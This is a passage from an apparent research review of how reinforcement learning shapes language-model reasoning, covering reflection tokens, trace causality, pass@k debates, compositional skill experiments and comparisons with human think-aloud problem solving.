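The opposite of forcing "Wait" is to forbid it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, made it practically impossible for several reasoning models to write "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "verify" and about a dozen similar words. Traces became shorter, and accuracy in mathematics hardly changed:

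| Model and test | Accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 71.3% | −16% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 68.0% | −31% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 81.3% → 83.3% | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | −14% |

Each test has 30 problems, so every change in the table amounts to less than one problem. Accuracy fell more on some visual tasks. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, the accuracy of the model Kimi-VL fell from 34.8% to 27.5% while its traces became 60% shorter.

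The models still reflected to some extent without the banned words. In one of its shorter traces, Qwen3-32B identified an invalid solution to an equation and discarded it. Wang and colleagues think that the ban makes reflection less frequent but more selective. Their result therefore shows that these models don't need the usual words for reflection, but they may still need to check their work.

The alternative to banning tokens is to tell the model in the prompt not to reflect. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that such an instruction can change the whole course of the reasoning, while a ban acts only where the model would have written a banned word. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt meant to make the models skip their reasoning. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 then fell to 46.7%, although the model also had a lower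 length limit. The model evidently needed much of its reasoning, even though it did not need the word "wait".

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

In some tasks, the trace may contribute nothing at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's traces short after each token and measured how likely the model then was to give its eventual answer. If $p_k$ is that probability after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ is the probability after the full trace of $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

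$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.69 when one is 0 and the other is 1. If a model has no idea of the answer for the first half of its trace and is certain of it from then on, its CIR would be about 0.35. Adding a long stretch of checking at the end would lower the score, even though the earlier reasoning was essential. But if the model became certain this suddenly, a CIR below 0.1 would mean it settled on its answer within about the first seventh of the trace.

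Yu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzles and problems, rewarding only the result. During training, CIR fell on 19 of them, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose on others, including Countdown, and did so reliably where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

A further test checked whether another model could work out the answer from a trace. With any statement of the answer removed, the trace became less informative on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a task that involved rearranging a matrix, accuracy improved while the trace shrank to a vague plan.

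The strongest evidence comes from training the same model to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where the trace had become both unimportant and uninformative, accuracy was similar or better without it, so no visible behavior can have been necessary for the gain. Yu and colleagues could make the trace matter again, either by fine-tuning on a few good traces before RL or by rewarding CIR and informativeness along with correct answers. The second method matched the accuracy of ordinary RL, so the model could succeed with or without relying on its trace.

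This was a small model, tested on tasks it could often solve without writing out its reasoning. An AIME problem usually takes more calculation than a model can do before it starts to write, so the model's answer should depend more on the trace.

### Recovery from planted errors

If checking is useful, a model should be able to recover from an error planted in its reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this in nine open models. They took correct reasoning traces, changed the text at one of five points and let the same model continue eight times. The changes included a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic.

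The models usually still reached the right answer in most of the eight tries. Sentences expressing doubt, which normally made up about 15% of a trace, became more common just after the change and returned to normal within about five sentences. However, most of these models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the results are weak evidence about what RL contributes. The test also used only problems that every model had already solved. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) reports less encouraging results from 13 models of very different sizes. Planted arithmetic errors reduced the smallest models' accuracy by 50–60%, though the accuracy of larger models fell much less.

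When another model reworded the trace so far without changing its content, accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change, including the introduction of errors. The share of sentences expressing doubt in the continuation fell to about 8%, and in most models the traces became much shorter. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. But rewording changes the whole style of a trace, and may lower accuracy simply by leading a model to stop sooner. Wang and colleagues removed the usual words of doubt more directly and saw little loss of accuracy in mathematics.

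Adding "Wait" right after a planted change gives clearer evidence, because it changes only one word. On logic problems, when the planted text was an unrelated opening early in the trace, adding "Wait" raised the share of traces in which models recovered by 20.5 percentage points. After a wrong step, it raised that share by less than 1 point. The models may already have noticed most wrong steps, while an unrelated opening could lead them off topic for several sentences.

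Other experiments compare models before and after RL. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) starts both versions of an agent from the same 191 failed tool calls. The RL-trained version corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, versus 27.2% for the base version. Because both started from identical failures, the gap shows that the trained version was better at recovering from mistakes, not just at avoiding them. However, a failed tool call is easier to notice than an algebra mistake.

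A model might recover from errors more often because it detects them better, or because it makes better use of what it already detects. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested whether detection improved inside OLMo-2-1B at 13 points during RL. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained a simple classifier to detect them from the model's activations. They scored the classifier by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The score for errors made by adding 3 stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, with no trend larger than the measurement error, and the scores for two other kinds of error were equally flat. A similar classifier could distinguish early versions of the model from late ones using activations at the final answer, but could barely do so using activations at the reasoning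 steps.

This suggests that RL didn't improve the model's ability to detect errors, but the test is weak. Accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The first measurement came after 200 training steps, so it would have missed any earlier change. The result is also compatible with better recovery from errors, because a model can encode information about an error long before it learns to act on it.

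### Timing and frequency

Venhoff and colleagues argue that RL mostly teaches models when to use a reasoning behavior, and the experiments with "Wait" also suggest this. The word helped models that had wandered off topic but did harm when a rule inserted it regardless of the reasoning. It also can't be necessary for a large gain, since the models in 17 of the 18 runs that Kou and colleagues examined hardly used it after training.

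Making a model reflect more can help up to a point. Lin and colleagues changed one digit in the last step of 193 partial solutions, and their small Qwen model recovered from 8.8% of these errors before RL. They then pushed the model along an internal direction that makes reflective words more likely and responses longer. A moderate push raised recovery to 17.9%, but a push twice as strong lowered it to 7.3%, as responses drifted or hit the length limit. They report that RL improves recovery and that longer responses alone don't explain the improvement.

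An internal measure of confidence may trigger a model's reflection. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* identifies such a signal in three reasoning models and shows that raising or lowering it changes how likely the models are to backtrack after proposing an answer.

But good timing can't be the whole explanation, because the base model already has much of the information about where to intervene. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty about the next token predicted where RL had changed the probabilities most, with an AUROC of up to 0.98. Applying power sampling only at those places gave no improvement. The base model lacked a good way to choose what to write there. Most of the trained model's text at those places was ordinary wording, which is hard to describe as a well-timed check.

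The evidence therefore suggests that the usefulness of reflection depends more on its timing than on its frequency. It doesn't show that reflection, even when well timed, produces most of the gain. To help test this, Zhang and colleagues propose borrowing only the trained model's reflective tokens, at the places where it would write them, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts the same words equally often. A second run could borrow everything except those tokens. If accuracy stayed near 18% in that run, the gain would come mainly from choices that counts of reasoning behaviors don't include.

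## Whether RL builds strategies the base model lacked

After RL, a model may solve problems that its base model failed on every try. Researchers disagree about whether it has then learned a new strategy or only uses an old one more often. Much of the disagreement comes from three meanings of "new":

| Meaning of "new" | Evidence it would take |
|---|---|
| Impossible before: the base model would never produce it, however many responses it gave | Proof that its probability was exactly zero |
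| Out of practical reach: the base model would produce it too rarely for anyone to find | Many failed tries before RL and regular successes after it |
| Newly assembled: the base model had the parts but didn't combine them | Signs of the parts, but not the combination, before RL |

Even before RL, a language model gives some probability to every finite text, because it gives some probability to every possible next token. Yue and colleagues note that even drawing tokens completely at random would eventually produce a correct solution, after an astronomical number of tries. Some texts do have a probability of zero if sampling is restricted, for example to the five most likely tokens at each step.

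The other two meanings often overlap. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It then completes the solution about once in 10 million tries. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the solution 35% of the time. Researchers could fairly describe this as either amplifying ten existing habits or creating a new ability.

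### The case for reweighting

Yue and colleagues make the best-known case that RL only redistributes probability among solutions the base model already had. They compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 tries per problem.

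The trained models also solved few problems that they had not solved before RL. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, an instruction-tuned Qwen model solved 23 before RL and 20 after it, including only one it had not solved before.

Coverage kept shrinking as training went on, even on the training problems themselves:

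| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

RL makes a model's responses less varied, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the loss. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling more random, to match the base model's variety, it still fell behind at large *k*. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning traces stayed above its base model at every *k* they tested. They suggest that there are too many possible texts for a model to explore without guidance from pretraining, since most attempts that stray far from what it learned there are nonsense and earn no reward.

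Their most direct evidence about strategies, as opposed to solved problems, comes from perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. If a response has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid \text{question},\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

For two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical responses. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model was already likely to produce such reasoning.

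However, perplexity averages over all tokens, so a few unlikely choices hardly affect it. If a 1,000-token response contains five crucial tokens, each of which the base model would choose 1% of the time, they raise the response's perplexity by only about 2%. Yet the base model would make all five choices about once in 10 billion tries. This matters because, as the token-borrowing experiments showed, a small share of the tokens can account for most of the gain from RL.

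### The argument about what RL can reinforce

A mathematical argument points the same way. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, consider an idealized form of RL that raises accuracy on one question while staying as close as possible to the base model. If the base model answers correctly with probability $c$, this training multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor:

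$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{1-c+e^{\beta}c}$$

$\beta$ sets how strongly training favors the reward. If accuracy before training, $c$, is 0.1 and $e^\beta$ is 9, training multiplies the probability of each correct response by 5, so accuracy rises from 10% to 50%. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A method that appears in 1% of correct responses before training still appears in 1% of them afterward.

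This account treats RL as adjusting the model's answers to each question separately, so it leaves out how training on one question changes answers to others. The claim that RL can't reinforce what the model never samples is therefore true only of a reward's direct effect.

The idealized calculation also can't explain the losses. In it, the chance of success never falls on any question, so pass@*k* can't fall for any *k*. If real training lowers pass@*k* at large *k*, it must be doing something besides this simple reweighting. It may lead the model to rely on one method and stop using others that worked on different problems.

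### What a pass@*k* curve can show

Two pass@*k* curves tend to meet at large *k* even when the models differ greatly. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each problem and another has a 60% chance. With 256 tries per problem, the first model solves 92% of them. This shows that the weaker model can solve these problems, but a model that needs hundreds of tries hardly has the same command of a strategy as one that usually succeeds on the first.

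A crossing is more informative because it shows that RL made some problems harder for the model, provided the gap between the curves is too large to be chance. If RL had raised the chance of success on every problem, the trained model's curve would never fall below the base model's.

A curve is an average, so it may not show which problems changed. On one set of logic and language questions, Wu and colleagues found that a model solved 12 before RL and 12 after, but only 10 questions were in both groups. Curves also can't show much new ability when the base model already solves nearly every problem. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that earlier negative results hold only on tasks where the base model already did well.

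A curve also cannot show that a success rate is zero. After *n* tries with no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For 8,192 tries, this is about 0.037%, or one success in 2,700 tries.

Finally, the score depends only on answers. A base model might find an answer by trying every case, and the trained model by a short derivation. Both would count as solving the problem, even though RL had changed the strategy. The score can also rise without a new strategy, if the trained model solves a new problem by using an old strategy with fewer arithmetic mistakes.

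### Training for longer

ProRL, an Nvidia project, tested whether ordinary training runs are too short to build new strategies. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version of GRPO designed to keep the model exploring. For example, training penalized the model for drifting from a reference model, and the researchers periodically updated that reference. The starting model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it wasn't a true base model. The researchers concluded that prolonged RL can solve problems the starting model fails even with extensive sampling.

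Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, later tested the same models with far more tries. On some tasks the advantage lasted, on others it disappeared, and on a few it reversed:

| Task | One try, before → after RL | Many tries, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, hard version | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048 tries) |
| Graph coloring, 20 points | 0% → 88.1% | 90.1% → 100% (4,096 tries) |
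| Boxnet, a planning task | 2.4% → 9.7% | 34.5% → 49.2% (16,384 tries) |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 tries) |

Coloring a graph means giving each point a color so that no two connected points match. On graphs with 20 points, the base model solved none of the problems in two tries, 19% in 64 tries and 90% in 4,096. A researcher who allowed only a few tries per problem would have wrongly concluded that RL created this ability.

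Of 3,404 questions from many tests, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model had failed, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes are due to luck. If a model has a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each try, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 tries. Testing the same model twice would produce an apparent gain on about 23% of such questions and an apparent loss on another 23%. But luck alone should produce similar numbers of gains and losses, so the excess of losses is probably real.

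Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. This fits Yuan and colleagues' point that RL can add more where the starting model is weak. But Wu and colleagues compared answers, not methods, so the result doesn't show that the gains came from new strategies.

### Combining known skills

Yuan and colleagues designed an experiment in which the parts of a strategy were known in advance. They taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters, then used RL to train it on problems that combined two of them. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* writes it twice, *f* turns "abc" into "cba", and *g* turns that into "cbacba".

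Yuan and colleagues report that after RL, the model could handle pairs of functions it hadn't practiced together, and chains of more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's individual operations. Training the model to predict text from the same data produced none of these results. RL on single functions improved the model's use of each function but not its ability to combine them.

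These results are good evidence that RL can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, but other experiments found that having the separate skills is often not enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL extended the model's ability to chains of three to five parts only if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each of them above 69%, yet the models usually failed problems that required two at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills was a poor way to teach models to combine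 them.

Results also depend on the kind of combination. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects. Its success rate on features it hadn't seen together, such as moving boxes and gravity, rose from near zero to 60–70%. The paper attributes this to the structure of code, which lets a model join two working modules without inventing a new line of reasoning.

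Countdown solutions also have parts that a model can reuse. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked the shape of the expressions a model wrote during RL. The model learned to handle more numbers than it had seen in training, as well as expressions with unfamiliar shapes. It learned balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) first, but remained unreliable on expressions nested on the right, such as *a* − (*b* ÷ (*c* + *d*)). One possible reason is that a model writing from left to right has to choose *a* before it has worked out the rest.

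None of this shows what the model could do before RL. Large language models are pretrained on a great deal of code and mathematics in which one operation feeds into another. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore object that Yuan and colleagues can't tell whether the model learned to combine functions during RL or could already do so after pretraining.

### An artificial grammar with known parts

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on data they controlled completely. The data was based on rewriting rules for a 20-letter alphabet. Each rule expands a letter into a string of two to six letters, and each string belongs to only one letter, so a model can also contract it back. During pretraining, the model saw random chains of expansions and contractions, each step applying one rule.

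RL then gave the model a long string to contract to a single letter. Three of the rules are q → nd, s → iq and a → qs. With these, the model can contract "ndiq" to "a" in three steps:

| Step | Rule applied in reverse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nd becomes q | qiq |
| 2 | iq becomes s | qs |
| 3 | qs becomes a | a |

The model can also take valid shortcuts. A *macro contraction* does several dependent steps at once, such as going straight from "qiq" to "a". A *parallel contraction* does independent steps at once, such as going from "ndiq" to "qs". Pretraining included no examples of either. The reward depended only on the format and final letter, so an invalid shortcut could also earn it.

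A limit of 256 tokens made shortcuts necessary. Level 1 problems fit within the limit using ordinary steps, while each higher level needed one more step than the last. RL used levels 1 to 3, and the tests went up to level 5. Before RL, the model solved few of the harder problems even with many tries:

| Tries per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
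| 256 | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% |

After RL, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 tries. Before RL, it had no successes in 16,384 tries at each level. Although there were only 16 test problems per level, this implies an average success rate below about 1 in 5,500, so solving them was impractical but not necessarily impossible. The token limit contributed to these failures, since a model that used only ordinary steps would have run out of tokens. RL added the compressed method to a model that could already apply the rules one at a time.

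Abdulsalam and colleagues could watch this method develop because a program could check every step. Early in training, the model mostly got better at ordinary contractions. Macro contractions began to rise around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered ordinary ones by about 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. The model found new macros fastest around iteration 10,000, and by the end most of its macro steps reused ones it had found earlier. It had built up a stock of methods, which would be hard to explain as lucky guesses. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning took many invalid shortcuts, found fewer macros and reused them less.

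#### Why the order of the pretraining steps mattered

To test what pretraining has to supply, the researchers also varied how strongly the pretraining data favored contractions. If three expansions and one contraction were possible, a weight of 1 gave the contraction a 1 in 4 chance, and a weight of 4 gave it a 4 in 7 chance. RL never reliably produced the shortcuts at low weights, but at higher weights they appeared earlier and more often.

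Higher weights make contractions more common and also make one contraction more likely to follow another. To separate these effects, Abdulsalam and colleagues built a data set with about the same share of contractions as a weight of 2 produces, but with fewer of them in a row. The model trained on it behaved much like one trained with a weight of 1. The frequency of contractions in the training data therefore mattered less than whether several occurred in a row.

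If this also holds for ordinary text, a few documents that follow a line of reasoning through many steps might prepare a model better than many isolated examples of checks or subgoals. Counting how often these behaviors appear in pretraining data could miss that difference.

### Boolean circuits in a language model

Each shortcut in the grammar is a fixed string, so the small model might only have memorized the ones that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which had to simplify Boolean circuits step by step. These circuits combine true and false values using gates such as XOR, which outputs "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

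For example, B XOR B is always false, and A XOR false is just A. An ordinary solution removes these gates one at a time, while a macro reduces A XOR (B XOR B) to A in one step. The researchers replaced the gthe gates' names with meaningless tokens and fine-tuned the model on single-gate steps only. They then applied GRPO with a 128-token limit and a reward for the final answer.

Before RL, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose single-step solutions fit within the limit, but rarely solved harder ones even in 1,024 tries. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of the four harder levels, respectively, within 16 tries. All these solutions used at least one valid macro, and none relied on an invalid step.

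Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing strings. Its use of four kinds of macro shows how far the learning carried over:

| Macro (X and Y can be any expression) | Needed during RL | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
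| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The first three all remove a part that is always true or always false. The fourth works for a different reason, and the model never used it correctly. So RL taught the model an operation it could apply to a closely related case, but not a general ability to find simplifications.

This experiment rules out help from pretraining less firmly than the grammar does. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data surely included Boolean algebra, and once the model had learned what the tokens meant, it might have recognized familiar identities. Its failure on the fourth macro is some evidence against this, because that macro is a standard textbook law.

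### When a learned strategy fails on harder problems

A model can also learn a good strategy and then abandon it when the problems change. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for two inputs that would produce it. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 3142. The model can work backward, since the 3 must come from 3 or 8, the 1 from 1 or 6, and so on. It could instead try the 10,000 possible four-digit inputs one at a time.

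After RL, the model reached about 90% accuracy on new functions of the same kind as in training, and worked backward in 85% of its responses. When the outputs were longer or the functions changed the length of the string, it worked backward in fewer than 50% of its responses. It instead tried complete inputs one by one, often until it ran out of tokens. Accuracy was only 6% on functions that changed the length. When problems differed only in requiring more answers, accuracy stayed above 80%.

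These figures alone don't show that the change of strategy caused the failures. The model might have started guessing because it had already failed to work backward, particularly with functions that no longer matched input and output digit by digit. Pang and Wang's second experiment, which trained another copy on an equal mix of the original problems and problems with exactly one correct input, helps distinguish these explanations. On the harder tests, this copy worked backward almost twice as often and was much more accurate, but its accuracy on familiar problems was about the same.

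The second copy's training problems were less like the test, because the test always required several answers. Pang and Wang suggest that problems with one answer make each backward step more certain, so RL reinforces the habit more strongly. If so, two models with the same accuracy on familiar problems can differ greatly in how firmly they have learned a strategy, and a pass@*k* curve on those problems wouldn't show this.

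### How far RL moves the model

Another way to study the question is to look at the model's parameters. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested whether RL changes a model so little that a linear approximation can describe the result. If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before training and $\theta$ for those after it, the approximation of the model's output is

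$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f(x)\big|_{\theta_0}\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

When the approximation closely matches the trained model, the model has kept nearly the same internal features and has mainly learned to weight them differently. The researchers compared the token probabilities of each trained model and its approximation using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with RL, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models fine-tuned on example solutions. The lowest figure came from a model that had started as a true base model.

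This supports the view that RL builds on what pretraining provides, but it doesn't rule out new strategies in the practical sense. The approximation describes one token at a time, and modest changes can compound over the many choices that make up a solution. In the ten-step example, they turned a one-in-10-million solution into a common one. Nobody has reported whether the grammar model, which developed new methods, also stayed close to its linear approximation.

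Nguyen and colleagues also offer an explanation for the conflicting pass@*k* results. They trained copies of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on easy problems, hard problems or the full set, and measured pass@128:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

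Training on hard problems preserved coverage best, although it gained at most about one point over no training. When this training continued for four times as long, overall pass@128 fell because the model lost the ability to solve easier problems. That drop hid progress on the problems the starting model had never solved, where pass@128 kept rising. This could explain why ProRL gained more in domains outside mathematics, where the starting model had less ability to lose.

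### Which claims hold up

Yue and colleagues showed that much of the gain from ordinary RL in mathematics and code comes from more reliably solving problems the base model could already sometimes solve, and that this often narrows the range of problems the model can handle. They also concluded that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. That is nearly true by definition if it only means that the base model gives every path some probability, but too strong if it means the base model could find every path in practice. In the grammar experiment, RL produced a method that was absent from the pretraining data and solved problems the model had failed in thousands of tries.

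The evidence that RL builds new strategies is also limited. In the clearest cases, the model already knew the parts of the strategy, and a token limit or the design of the problems forced it to combine them. Ordinary mathematics training may not force models to do this. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) rejects reweighting as a full explanation, but describes experiments in which RL mostly made models carry out familiar methods more reliably, while weak planning limited their performance on unfamiliar problems.

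None of these experiments shows RL producing a strategy whose component steps the base model lacked. In most of *OMEGA*'s tests, accuracy stayed near zero when problems required a different kind of solution from those in training, and the simulation-writing model did no better on new kinds of motion. Longer training or better exploration might change that. The best-supported account so far is that RL can combine steps the base model already knows into methods it would almost never have completed.

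## How far the learned reasoning resembles human problem solving

The steps that RL reinforces and combines come mostly from pretraining text. People wrote most of that text, so a trained model's reasoning should look at least partly human. Psychologists and mathematicians described versions of all four behaviors decades before anyone counted them in reasoning traces.

### Means-ends analysis and Pólya's advice

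In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began asking people to think aloud while they worked on logic exercises and puzzles. They treated each transcript as the record of a search. The person starts from one state of the problem, applies an operation to reach another, and repeats this until they reach the goal or give up. According to *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), such transcripts informed the General Problem Solver, an early program meant to simulate human thought.

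That program used *means-ends analysis*. It compared the current state with the goal, then looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. If it couldn't apply the operation yet, it set a subgoal of making the operation possible. In Newell and Simon's everyday example, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car needs a new battery, so the parent's next goal is to get one.

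The mathematician George Pólya gave similar advice to students in *How to Solve It* (1945), telling them to understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out and then look back at the result. One of the book's examples of working backward is to fetch exactly six quarts of water with a nine-quart pail and a four-quart pail. To end with six quarts in the large pail, you could fill it and pour off three, which works if the small pail already holds one quart. You can get that one quart by filling the large pail and pouring off four quarts twice, so the plan now starts from something you can do.

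| Behavior in traces | Human counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Pólya's looking back | Pólya also wanted students to check the argument and look for another route to the result. A Countdown check only compares a number with the target. |
| Backtracking | Returning to an earlier state after a dead end | People have to remember the earlier state, and chess players often go back to the position on the board. A model can still read its earlier text. |
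| Subgoal setting | Subgoals in means-ends analysis | Newell and Simon's subgoals arise from a specific obstacle. A numbered heading in a trace may only be layout. |
| Backward chaining | Pólya's working backward | Pólya's method continues back to something already available. A trace may name one requirement and then calculate forward. |

### People playing almost the same game

Wurgaft and colleagues asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, a version of Countdown with four numbers and a fixed target. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to convert 4,947 usable transcripts into graphs of the combinations each person had considered.

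People set a subgoal in only 9.0% of trials, and 58% of participants never set one. The graphs represent a subgoal as a step back from the target, so they combine subgoal setting with backward chaining. The most common subgoal was a pair of numbers to multiply, such as 4 and 6. People solved 65% of the puzzles when they set one subgoal, 53% when they set none and 47% when they set several, perhaps because they set a second subgoal mainly after the first had failed. These differences were weaker or not significant when other language models coded the transcripts.

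The rarity of subgoals is consistent with what happened to the primed Llama, which used both behaviors less as it trained on Countdown. The puzzle may explain both results. Means-ends analysis needs a measure of distance from the goal, and numerical distance works poorly in Countdown. If the target is 24 and only a 3 is left to use, 8 can reach the target through multiplication, but 23 can't reach it even though it is numerically closer.

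Models also search this game broadly instead of planning far ahead. *ARBOR* (2026), a paper on finding errors in long traces, describes their attempts as a shallow fan, in which the model tries one combination after another from the same starting point and switches about every seven steps. On logic-grid puzzles, the traces form a long chain of deductions with a switch only about every 40 steps. A trace's shape therefore depends heavily on the task, and a resemblance to human problem solving on one kind of puzzle may not hold on another.

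### People and models on the same problems

The most direct comparison of human and model reasoning is in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 30 problems that needed no expert knowledge: ten story problems, ten that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended case analyses. They collected 1,346 think-aloud transcripts from 236 people, and one trace per problem from each of 15 models. GPT-4.1 scored every trace on 28 elements of reasoning, with 0 for absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for clearly present. The researchers then adjusted the scores for length.

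Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 appeared more often there. The gap looks different once correct and incorrect answers are separated:

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Backward chaining | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
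| Goal management | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |

The models checked and backtracked more than people did in correct attempts, but less in incorrect ones. An overall average doesn't show this, because only 38% of the people's answers were correct, while the scores imply that about 80% of the models' were. The figures for incorrect model traces are rough because there were only about 90 of them, and they may come mostly from open-ended problems, where the models checked less anyway. Correctness is also loosely defined for open-ended problems. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference when a problem had no fixed answer, so the grading may favor answers that sound like a model's.

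Human reasoning tends to lose coherence in failed attempts, while a model's failed traces are almost as coherent as its successful ones. The messiness of spontaneous speech can explain only part of this difference, because the people who succeeded were also speaking, and their coherence score was nearly as high as the models'. People who failed also talked more about their own limits, such as not being good at that type of problem.

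One problem was about a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant and the model Olmo-3-7B both identified a mismatch in communication styles. The participant explained that slow replies hurt because texting was a way to stay connected and reassured. The model wrote more than twice as much, analyzing what "the user described" from an outsider's perspective.

As the problems became more open-ended, people kept checking their work at about the same rate, while the models checked much less. Scores for managing goals rose by 0.09 for people and fell by 0.39 for the models. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned to check their work by being rewarded for verifiable answers, and so check less where nobody can verify the result. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare models before and after RL, and more than half of the 15 models learned to reason by imitating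 DeepSeek-R1.

The models also often skipped Pólya's first piece of advice, which is to understand the problem. In a larger collection of model traces, 45% of the traces on diagnosis problems began by deducing consequences, whereas successful traces more typically began by picking out the relevant facts. Prompts describing the order of steps in successful traces raised the five strongest models' accuracy on open-ended problems by 9.7 percentage points, but lowered the five weakest models' accuracy by an average of 3.6 points across all problem types.

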